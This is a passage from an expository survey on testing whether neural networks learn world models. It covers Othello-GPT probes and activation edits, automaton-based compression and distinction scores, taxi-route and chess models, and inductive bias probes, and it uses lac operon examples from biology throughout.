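Suppose that the probe reads board $B$ from the activations, and $B'$ is the same board with one disc changed from white to black. Training a probe means adjusting its weights to reduce its loss. For the edit, Li and colleagues kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations instead:

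$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the gap between the board decoded by the probe and the target board $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. After several steps, the probe's output is $B'$. The network continues its calculation from the edited activations.

Editing a single layer is not enough, because later layers also draw on information from before the edit. When Li and colleagues changed the disc on square C4 in one layer, the next layer changed it back. After they repeated the edit in later layers, the network stopped restoring the disc. The best results came from editing the fourth layer and all the layers after it, always at the most recent move.

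Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to boards a real game could reach. If the new board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves on that list plus the legal moves missing from it. Measured against the new board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so any case with an error has at least two. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of the edited cases had no errors.

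Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game could reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more impressive because the training games can't have contained any of these boards, so a network that had stored whole positions with their legal moves could not have looked them up.

The edits are also evidence against the possibility that the probe computed the board itself from a record of moves that the network used in some other way. If it had, changing the activations until the probe output a different board would be unlikely to produce the correct new set of legal moves so consistently. The tests show that the board representation influences the network's output, but they do not show that the network always relies on it. Editing five layers also overrides much of the network's normal calculation, including its ability to undo the change.

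Li and colleagues also used edits to measure which squares matter for a particular move. They changed each square in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because expert players choose moves for strategic reasons.

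### Black and white, or mine and yours

Because linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. They studied the same network, but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes were 99.6% accurate with these labels, compared with about 75% with "black" and "white".

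Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two descriptions. "Mine" means black when black is about to move, and white when white is. No weighted sum of "mine or yours" and "whose turn" gives the right colour in all four cases, but a two-layer probe can easily combine them to do so.

This explains the earlier scores quite well. Suppose a linear probe can identify every empty square but has to guess the colour of every disc. About 47% of squares are occupied, and the probe would get half of those wrong, so its error rate would be about 23.5%. Li and colleagues' linear probes had error rates between 20.4% and 23.1% on the network trained on synthetic games.

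Nanda and colleagues' score for an untrained network is less useful as a check. The error rate is at least 63%, worse than always answering "empty", which suggests that the probe learned very little. A better comparison is their baseline that picks the most common state for each square at each move number, without using the network. It is right 61.8% of the time, which shows how accurate a probe could be by knowing only how far the game has gone.

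The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,w_{\text{mine}}$$

This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the gradient method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors. They also found that some of the network's attention heads (components that collect information from earlier moves) alternate between the two players' moves. This is independent evidence that the network organises the game around "mine" and "yours".

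The description is natural in hindsight, because a player of either colour follows the same rules. But the researchers who first looked for the board described it in terms of black and white, as most people would, and Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. A low score from a linear probe may mean that the network lacks the property or that the researcher described it in the wrong terms. A more powerful probe can succeed despite the wrong description, but then it is harder to tell how much of the computation the probe did itself.

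The form of the probe matters as well as its labels. Linear probing treats the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe with one vector for each square, one for each state, and a rule for binding squares to states. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes, and edits based on it left almost no errors. Lee and colleagues also recovered the linear probes' directions from its parameters. The linear probes were accurate, but by design they couldn't show that "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine" share a component.

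This problem is harder in biology because nobody knows in advance which description a model might use. A researcher might probe for whether a culture contains lactose when the model represents whether the repressor is blocking the DNA. In ordinary cells without glucose, each can be inferred from the other, but in a mutant with no repressor, the DNA is unblocked whether or not lactose is present. In Othello, a researcher can try both sets of labels and see which works better, since the full state is available in either form.

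### A board built from many local rules

Probes and edits don't show how the network works out the board. Othello-GPT seems to use a much messier method than a programmer would. A programmer would probably write one short procedure that starts from the new disc, checks each of the eight directions, and changes the colour of any trapped discs.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a neuron that earlier researchers had found in one of the network's first layers. If a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, because the four squares are in a line and the move may well have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against a disc on D4. If the player trapped discs only in another direction, B4 and C4 haven't changed and the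 neuron pushes the wrong way, but later layers usually correct the mistake. The rule works only at that place on the board.

The 2024 analysis that identified this neuron also found many others that respond to one or a few patterns of discs and raise the probability of the move that those patterns make legal. The results suggested that Othello-GPT probably uses many independent rules, but they did not rule out that the network had also learned a compact general procedure.

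Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes/no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activity. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons.

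Singh and colleagues also tested individual patterns, since a move can be legal because of a diagonal line of discs in one position and a row in another. For each of 48 squares away from the centre, they switched off the neurons that matched one such pattern. The move's probability fell by more than 90% in 34.4% of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 7.9% of positions where a different pattern did. The difference shows that the neurons do roughly what their trees describe. But the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the targeted positions, so the network has other ways of finding legal moves.

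Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this. They compared the first layer at which the network had the whole board right with the first at which it had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game onwards, the legal moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Most of the few empty squares left late in the game are legal moves, so a rough shortcut can identify them without the full board. Editing the network's internal board still worked in these late positions, leaving an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, so the network uses both the board and the shortcuts.

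Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the network gives to all illegal moves. This total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58. This figure and the 0.01% error rate can both be true of the same network, because the error rate counts only its top choice, and a network can rank a legal move first while still giving some probability to many illegal ones. Linear probes on the network's activations could distinguish legal from illegal moves and identify which rule an illegal move had broken.

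Cao and colleagues argue that reading the board from a model reveals little about whether it has captured the rules. They point out that a version trained on championship games sometimes treats the same board as different states when different moves led to it.

### Repeating the test on other games and models

Researchers have found similar representations in other networks. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports that linear probes can read the pieces on a chessboard from the activations of chess-playing models, and that editing those representations changes the predicted moves as expected.

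In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on a mixture of standard Othello games and games with the same board but different rules. In one variant, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Probes trained on standard games worked almost as well for editing the network's internal board state in the altered games as probes trained on the altered games.

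This makes the board representation look more like a general description of a position than a by-product of one set of rules. It also means that finding the board in a network doesn't show which rules the network applies to it. Chawla and colleagues define a world model as any representation from which the state can be reconstructed. *Emergent World Beliefs* also requires the representation to change over time roughly as the real state does. Probes and edits provide strong evidence that a network meets the first definition, but much weaker evidence that it meets the second.

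Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of synthetic games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. If the second move had been as reliable as the first, the rate would have stayed below about 0.2%. Starting from a model already trained on ordinary language didn't help and often made the results worse.

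Yuan and Søgaard wanted to avoid the weaknesses of probes, so they tested whether different models had learned similar representations, without probing for the board or editing it. For each pair of models, they looked for a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, then measured how similar the activations were after mapping. The scores ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model of Othello than the earlier probing results.

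That conclusion is hard to accept, because the models compared had trained on only 20,000 games. On synthetic games, BART and Mistral had a similarity score of 97.2% in one version of the test, yet after that much training each chose an illegal move about a third of the time. So two models can have very similar representations without either having a reliable model of the game. The representations might be similar because both models keep a record of the same moves.

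Fitting a map also raises the similarity by itself. When Chawla and colleagues rotated sets of random probe directions to fit each other as closely as possible, the similarity reached 0.68. Their setup was different, so 0.68 isn't a baseline for Yuan and Søgaard's scores, but it shows why those scores need one. The error rates do show that many kinds of network can learn to make legal moves, but the evidence that a network does so by representing the board still comes mainly from the probes and edits.

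### Can many local rules be a world model?

Several philosophers and AI researchers treat Othello-GPT as a clear example of a world model. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to hearing someone call out moves in a game, then finding that they have laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that shows the exact position. The obvious conclusion is that the caller has been keeping track of the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says that the network learned an internal model of the rules as well as the board.

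Defenders of this position can say that a correct procedure looks like local rules inside such a network. A computer running a short program for checking Othello moves carries out a long series of small checks on particular squares. A network does many of these checks at the same time, so the short program would be hard to recognise even if the network were equivalent to it.

The network's design also prevents it from tracking the board as a person would, by remembering the last board and updating it after each move. At any layer, Othello-GPT can use only what earlier layers computed about previous moves. It completes the board for move 20 only in its later layers, so the early layers that process move 21 can't use the result. It has to reconstruct the board from the list of moves every time, in 8 layers, for games of up to 60 moves. A large set of rough rules that correct each other may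 be close to the best it can do.

The case against calling a collection of local rules a world model is that each rule can fail separately. A general rule for trapping discs, once learned, works anywhere on the board, but a rule about A4, B4 and C4 doesn't cover H4, G4 and F4. The network needs another rule for those squares and enough examples to learn it. If the training data left out part of the board, a program with the general rule would still play correctly there, while a collection of local rules would have a gap. Othello-GPT, with 25 million parameters, also occasionally makes illegal moves, while a correct program of a few dozen lines never does.

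Both arguments have merit, and which matters more depends on how much of the system the training data cover. Othello-GPT represents the state of the game and uses it to predict moves. When that representation is edited, its predictions are right for the new board, even if the board could never occur in a legal game. It tracks how the state changes with many local rules, which give the right answer almost everywhere. So it seems fair to say that Othello-GPT has a world model of Othello, though this doesn't imply that it has learned the rules in a general form.

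Othello is small enough, and the training data large enough, that a network could learn a separate rule for almost every case without needing the general rule for legal moves. A legal move needs a straight line that runs from the new disc through one or more of the opponent's discs to one of the player's own. Counting along every row, column and diagonal gives 960 such lines for the 60 playable squares. The 20 million training games contain about 1.2 billion moves, an average of more than a million for each line, although long lines are much rarer than short ones.

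Biological data have nothing like this coverage. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so there are about 200 million possible pairs of gene deletions, even without varying cell type, drugs or diet. Researchers have tested only a small fraction of these pairs. A model that learned local rules from papers could do very well on the genes and conditions that biologists often write about, yet have no rule for most of the others.

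## Testing whether a model treats equivalent states alike

One kind of test needs only a model's outputs, whereas probes and edits require access to its activations and a good guess about what to look for in them. If two histories leave a system in the same state, the same things can happen next, so a model of the system should allow the same continuations after both. If the histories lead to different states, the continuations it allows should differ. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a set of scores in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They found that models whose top choices were almost always legal often scored badly.

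### Why legal moves can hide a wrong map

The test applies to any system that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and token. An illegal token leads to a reject state that has no way out. For example, a street map is an automaton whose states are intersections and whose tokens are directions. "North" leads from one intersection to the next, or to the reject state if no street runs north.

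In Vafa and colleagues' definition, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold ε, usually set at 1%. A model has recovered the automaton if it accepts exactly the legal continuations after every possible history. They prove that a model does this if it accepts exactly the legal next tokens after every history, which seems to justify the common practice of checking whether a model's next move is legal.

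But a model can be nearly perfect at this without representing the state. Suppose two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 will almost always be right. Each column can have 1,001 different heights, and only one of them is full, so the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%.

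John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that any two different states in the smallest automaton for a set of rules have at least one continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other. A test can look for the failure in these continuations, but they may be long. For one pair of boards from the column game, the shortest such continuation has 4 moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal from both.

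The Myhill-Nerode boundary between two states is the set of shortest continuations that separate them. Each one is legal from the first state and illegal from the second, and becomes legal from both if its last token is removed. Scores based on the boundary exclude the vast number of continuations that both states share.

### Three scores and a four-disc example

Let $L(q)$ be the legal continuations from state $q$, and $L_m(s)$ the continuations that the model accepts after history $s$. For histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to states $q_1$ and $q_2$, let $B$ be the true boundary and $B_m$ the boundary implied by what the model accepts. Then

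$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|B_m|}$$

Distinction recall is the share of the true differences between two states that the model reproduces. Distinction precision is the share of the differences the model makes between them that are true. Compression precision applies the formula for distinction precision to two histories that lead to the same state. There are no true differences to find, so a pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both histories and 0 otherwise.

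The column game is small enough to work through when it has two columns that each hold two discs. Suppose a model treats a column as full only if the last two discs both went into it. The table lists every sequence of moves that can follow each of three short histories. In the table, "21" means a disc in column 2 and then one in column 1.

| Moves so far | Discs in columns 1 and 2 | Legal continuations | Continuations the model accepts |
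|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 and 1 | 1, 2, 12, 21 | 1, 2, 11, 12, 21 |
| 2, 1 | 1 and 1 | 1, 2, 12, 21 | 1, 2, 12, 21, 22 |
| 1, 1 | 2 and 0 | 2, 22 | 2, 21, 22 |

The first two histories lead to the same board, but the model accepts "11" only after the first, so its compression precision for the pair is 0. The first and third histories lead to different boards, and the true boundary between them consists of "1" and "21". The model's boundary contains only "1", because the model accepts "21" after both histories. It includes one of the two true differences, so its distinction recall is 1/2, and it includes no false ones, so its distinction precision is 1.

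Neither the compression score nor recall is much use alone. A model that accepts every move would get a perfect compression score, because it treats all histories alike, but its recall would be 0.

Larger systems have too many continuations to check them all, so Vafa and colleagues measured compression by sampling. For each pair of histories, they sampled 30 continuations from the model after one history and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. The pair failed if the model rejected any of them. More samples could only reveal more failures, so the reported compression scores are upper bounds.

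### Taxi rides in Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on taxi routes, each consisting of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and never showed them the map. The state is the taxi's current intersection and destination.

The first training set contained 2.9 million shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The second contained 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers added artificial traffic delays. The third contained 91 million random walks through the streets. The table gives the results, along with the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the current intersection.

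| Training data | Top choice is legal | Probe for intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | **0.10** | 0.35 | **0.20** |
| routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When Vafa and colleagues gave the model trained on shortest routes new pairs of origins and destinations, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. But in nine out of ten cases, the model accepted different continuations after two partial routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination.

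The random-walk model did much better, perhaps because random walks reach each intersection by many paths. It also had far more training data than the shortest-route model and about 17 times as many parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the routes. The random-walk model's compression score was 1.00 when the researchers compared only single next moves and 0.50 when they compared full continuations.

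The shortest-route model's low recall is partly to be expected from its training. It learned which turn an efficient driver makes, so it gives little probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way. But even with a probability threshold of one in a million, its recall was only 0.29. Its training is a weaker explanation for its poor compression score, because the best route from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

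The random-walk model's scores depend heavily on the threshold ε. Its compression precision was 0.16 at ε = 0.1 and 0.99 at ε = 0.000001, but its recall at the lower threshold was only 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold. That seems harsh at ε = 0.0001, where the random-walk model scored 0.79 on compression precision, 1.00 on distinction precision and 0.97 on recall.

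To make the errors visible, the researchers also drew the map implied by each model's routes. They collected routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections and used an algorithm that adds a street only when a route needs it, choosing a real street wherever possible. The random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have to pass over others. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just occasional random mistakes.

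The researchers used detours to test the practical effect. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one and let it continue. The destination always remained reachable. The shortest-route model produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 69% when each move had a 1% chance of a detour, and 8% when the chance was 10%. The training routes average about 40 moves, so a 1% chance puts a detour into roughly a third of routes. Nearly a third of routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its moves were detours.

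### A good map badly used

A model could fail these tests because its map is wrong or because it loses track of its position on an accurate map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and found the second problem.

The researchers averaged the model's activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction in activation space per intersection. These directions identified the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections tested. The researchers then chose two intersections one move from the same destination, each requiring a different turn. In the model's activations, they replaced the direction for the taxi's real position with the direction for the other intersection. The model made the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200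 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted the direction for a random intersection.

They also repeated the compression test on 146 pairs of histories, of which 94 failed. In every pair, including the failures, the model's activations after each history identified the correct shared intersection. The model therefore had the right state at the end of both histories and went wrong later, while following the continuation.

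Beckmann and colleagues attribute the problem to interference. The model represents thousands of intersections with overlapping directions, and the signal for the current one weakens when a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, which almost never happened in training. The signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest and lead to an illegal turn. When the researchers kept the histories fixed but moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still identified the shared intersection after both histories in 99.8% of cases. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the score on the original test from 0.52 to 0.69, so interference explains part of the problem but perhaps not all of it.

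A low compression score therefore shows that a model behaves inconsistently, but not why. The original diagnosis is better supported for the shortest-route model, because the same method identified only 12.7% of its intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The probe score of 0.91 in the table is much higher because it is a more lenient measure that averages over positions on typical routes.

More training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the random walks for six passes through the data, instead of the one pass Vafa and colleagues used. Ordinary next-token prediction reached a compression score of 0.65, and adding an objective that rewards the model for predicting its own next internal state raised the score to 0.71. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent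 Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training models to predict several tokens ahead improves compression on the taxi data, but Teoh and colleagues found no gain from it.

Researchers can also test for compression directly in a model's activations. For two histories, *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) divides the number of neurons active after both by the number active after either. This ratio should be high if the histories lead to the same state and low if they don't. On state-tracking tasks, transformers that wrote out their intermediate steps met both conditions, which the paper takes as evidence that they had recovered the automaton.

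### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. All of the championship version's games were legal when it chose every move, but only 5% were legal when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by another legal one. These results agree with the evidence from probes and edits that the first version tracks the board. They also suggest that the second version depends heavily on seeing the kinds of positions experts reach to play legally.

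"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that the clues so far allow, so two different lists of clues can lead to the same state. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, included GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. However, it scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures how often a model treats clue lists that lead to the same state alike, and 0.56 on recall, which measures how well it identifies the further clues that distinguish different states. The largest Qwen model had the best compression score, 0.53. These results are evidence that a model can solve puzzles accurately without treating equivalent states consistently, but they may not indicate how current models, which are far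 more capable, would do.

### Searching for a counterexample

The compression test has a weakness, which is that someone must choose a threshold. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid needing a threshold by looking only at the move a model chooses. They call a model sound if its choice is legal after every legal history, so a single counterexample disproves soundness. The method works even for systems that no finite automaton can describe, as long as somebody can say which moves are legal.

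Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models on lists of moves and searched for counterexamples by playing against them. The adversary makes only legal moves. In the strongest attack, it picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. The researchers ran each attack from 1,000 openings.

None of the models was sound. On ordinary test games, the models trained on large datasets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Yet the strongest attack forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained on 10 million random games. A model trained on 16 million human games had a failure rate a little under 40%, but this rose to 86% when each game began with 30 random legal moves per player, which moved play away from the positions people usually reach.

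The method can show that a model's rules have gaps, but a sound model might still have a poor world model. A model that always found one safe legal move would pass even if it could not distinguish other legal moves from illegal ones. The failure rates also depend on how good the attack is. Attacks that chose the moves to which the model assigned the lowest probability, as in one of the taxi detour tests, were usually no better than random play.

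Balogh and Jelasity also found only a weak connection between the board a linear probe reads from these models and the moves the models choose. An attack designed to confuse the probe was rarely effective, and in models trained on large datasets, most of the illegal moves it produced were illegal on the probe's board too. These results appear to conflict with the Othello edits, possibly because the probes read the last layer, by which point a model may already have used the board to choose its move. The successful Othello edits began in the middle of the network.

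### Keeping track over a long run

A more favourable result comes from language models trained specifically to predict changes of state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used simulated environments that an agent explores by typing commands such as "open the drawer". They fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of recorded interactions to predict the environment's reply to a command. The fine-tuned Qwen model predicted the next reply exactly 99.9% of the time in a household environment and 98.6% of the time in one built around elementary science tasks.

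To test long runs, the researchers let an agent complete whole tasks in an environment simulated by the language model, then replayed its commands in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start. With the Qwen model, this ratio averaged 0.96 in the household environment and 0.91 in the science environment, so small errors didn't usually build up enough to ruin a plan.

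In a simulated online shop, however, the average ratio was only 0.67, because the model couldn't predict the varied search results. Starting from real search results raised the ratio for one agent from 0.56 to nearly 1. The ratio also fell when weaker agents behaved differently from the one that supplied the training data. In the household and science environments, the language models received a full description of the initial state, which biologists almost never have. The experiment also didn't compare different histories that lead to the same state, so a model could do well on it and still fail a compression test.

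### The test applied to the lac operon

The simplified lac operon is a finite automaton, and a compression test for it is easy to write. Two descriptions start with the same kind of culture, which has glucose, no lactose and an intact repressor gene. In one, a researcher adds lactose and then removes the glucose. In the other, the researcher removes the glucose before adding lactose. Both cultures end up with lactose and no glucose, so every further experiment should have the same result in both. Removing the lactose should lower expression, and deleting the repressor gene should leave it high. A language model fails the test if it predicts that removing the lactose will lower expression after one order but not the other, even if it is right about most cultures.

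The distinction test can require more than one change at a time. Suppose two cultures contain both glucose and lactose, but only one has the repressor gene. Expression is low in both. Removing the glucose makes it high in both, while removing the lactose or deleting the repressor gene (which changes nothing in the mutant) leaves it low in both. No single change separates the two cultures, but removing both sugars does, because expression then stays low in the normal culture and becomes high in the mutant. A quiz that started from these cultures and asked about one change at a time would not show whether a model had kept track of the missing gene.

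The automaton also has fewer states than the table has rows. Once the repressor gene is gone, lactose no longer affects expression, so two mutant cultures that differ only in lactose will always respond alike if nobody can restore the gene. The eight rows then reduce to six states. Researchers who counted eight states would penalise a model for correctly treating those cultures alike.

### Choosing the state of a real cell

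Merging too many states is a worse problem. It happens with the real operon because the pump makes a cell's response depend on its history. According to *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network*, at a "maintenance" concentration of the artificial inducer TMG, the operon stays on in cells that already have the pump and off in cells without it.

Suppose two cultures are moved to the maintenance concentration of TMG, one from a medium rich in TMG and the other from a medium with none. Neither has glucose, and both have the repressor gene. The simplified table treats them as the same state, so a compression test based on it would require a model to predict the same expression in both. But the operon would be largely on in the first culture and off in the second, so the test would fail a model that had learned how the operon works and pass one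 that had learned only the table.

The amount of pump protein could be added to the state to fix this. Because that amount varies continuously, an automaton needs a cut-off between "enough" and "not enough", and the right cut-off depends on how fast the cells are growing. *Growth rate controls the sensitivity of gene regulatory circuits* estimates that, at one inducer level, cells that double every one to two hours need a few hundred molecules of the operon's protein to switch fully on. At that level, cells that have stopped growing are certain to switch on. The state therefore has to include growth rate too, which is also continuous.

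Chance also complicates the test, because cells in the same state may do different things, so a continuation can't simply be legal or illegal. *Heritable Change Caused by Transient Transcription Errors* describes single cells that grew into small colonies at the maintenance concentration. Their descendants mostly inherited the on or off state, but some cells switched at random. *The Effect of Stochasticity on the Lac Operon* used a computer model of the operon and found that the feedback amplifies random fluctuations most at intermediate inducer levels, the same range in which history matters.

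Probabilities offer a way round this. Teoh and colleagues use the idea of a belief state, which is a summary $b$ of a history $h$ that keeps everything relevant to predicting the future:

$$P(\text{future} \mid b(h)) = P(\text{future} \mid h)$$

Two histories are equivalent if they give every possible future the same probability. For the operon, a compression test would compare the predicted share of cells with the operon on after each history. The researcher would have to decide how large a difference counts as an error, so the test would still need a threshold, though in a different form.

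*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) points out that when the automaton test is extended to open-ended tasks, probabilities don't help if the question has no definite set of answers. "What will this culture do next?" has many true answers, about growth, metabolism or shape, so a biological test also has to specify what to measure and when.

For most cells, nobody knows which variables belong in the state. Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to finite automata as their main limitation, though they suspect that the ideas of compression and distinction will carry over to more complicated systems. Adversarial search doesn't need a finite automaton, but it does need a complete rule for what is legal. The rules of chess cover every position in a few pages, but biologists can settle most cases only by experiment.

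The test is still usable where experiments have compared the histories. Biologists know that a high concentration of inducer switches the operon on regardless of the cells' history, while at the maintenance concentration, whether it is on depends on their history. A language model should therefore predict the same outcome for both histories at the high concentration and different outcomes at the maintenance concentration. Where nobody has compared the histories, a model that predicts different outcomes for supposedly equivalent ones may be wrong, or the researcher may have left a relevant variable out of the state.

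## Testing what a model assumes when it learns a new task

Consistency tests examine a model without training it further, as when Vafa and colleagues compared the routes their Manhattan models would accept. But people often want to use a foundation model for a task it wasn't trained on. A biologist might take a model trained on gene activity and teach it, from a few dozen examples, to predict which cells a drug will kill. Many rules fit those examples, so the model's predictions for other cells depend on its inductive bias, the way it tends to generalise when more than one rule fits the data.

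Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive bias probe to measure this tendency. They start from the no-free-lunch theorem. No learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible rule for producing the data, so a method that does well on some rules must do worse on others. A model that has learned how a system works should do well on rules that depend on the system's state, just as someone who knows mechanics can learn to predict a new quantity about orbits from a few examples.

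### How the inductive bias probe works

The researcher chooses a state space and invents a small dataset in which the answer depends only on the state. In the simplest version, a coin toss for each state decides whether its answer is 0 or 1. The researcher then fine-tunes the model (continues its training) on this dataset and records its predictions for other inputs. In the main experiments, the researcher does this 100 times, each time starting from the original model with new coin tosses.

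The invented answers mean nothing, so the scores ignore accuracy and look at which inputs get the same answer. Let $\hat{m}_D(x)$ be the model's prediction for input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ the state that $x$ describes. The score for respecting state (R-IB) and the score for distinguishing state (D-IB) are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x_i) = \hat{m}_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big)$$

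$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x_i) = \hat{m}_D(x_j) \mid \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big)$$

Four descriptions of bacterial cultures, labelled A to D, illustrate how the scores work. Each culture starts with glucose, no lactose and an intact repressor gene. The model is fine-tuned on the answers for A and C and must predict the answers for B and D. Two coin tosses have four possible outcomes, so there are four datasets. For each description, the table lists two imaginary models' answers across the four datasets, always in the same order.

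| What the researcher does | Sugars at the end | Model that tracks the state | Model that goes by the last sugar named |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: adds lactose, removes glucose | lactose | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| B: removes glucose, adds lactose | lactose | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| C: adds lactose | both | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| D: removes glucose, adds lactose, adds glucose | both | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

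The model that tracks the state always gives A and B the same answer, and likewise C and D, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is 0.5 because the coin gives the two states the same answer half the time. The model that goes by the last sugar gives A and B the same answer in only two of the four datasets, so its R-IB is 0.5. It never separates A from D or B from C, although they are in different states, which lowers its D-IB to 0.25. As with compression and recall, neither score is very useful alone. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that a perfect model gets 1 and an uninformative one gets 0.

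The scores depend only on which inputs share a state, so it doesn't matter whether a network represents an Othello disc as "black" or as "mine". That choice determined whether linear probes succeeded.

Planets need a more general version, because two orbits are almost never in exactly the same state and the answers are numbers. Instead of asking whether two answers match, the researcher measures how well one predicts the other across the invented datasets:

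$$\hat{I}(x_i, x_j) = -\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_D\big[\ell\big(h(\hat{m}_D(x_i)), \hat{m}_D(x_j)\big)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ measures error, and $h$ is a function that may adjust the first answer before the comparison. In the planetary experiment, $h$ leaves the first answer unchanged and $\ell$ is the squared difference, so $\hat{I}$ is high when the model consistently gives similar answers for two orbits.

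How similar the answers should be depends on how close the two states are and how little data the model has seen. To estimate this, the researchers run the same procedure on an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state instead of the input. They group pairs of inputs by the oracle's value of $\hat{I}$ and average the model's value within each group. If the model generalises as the oracle does, its average in each group matches the oracle's value.

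### Predicting planets without Newton's law

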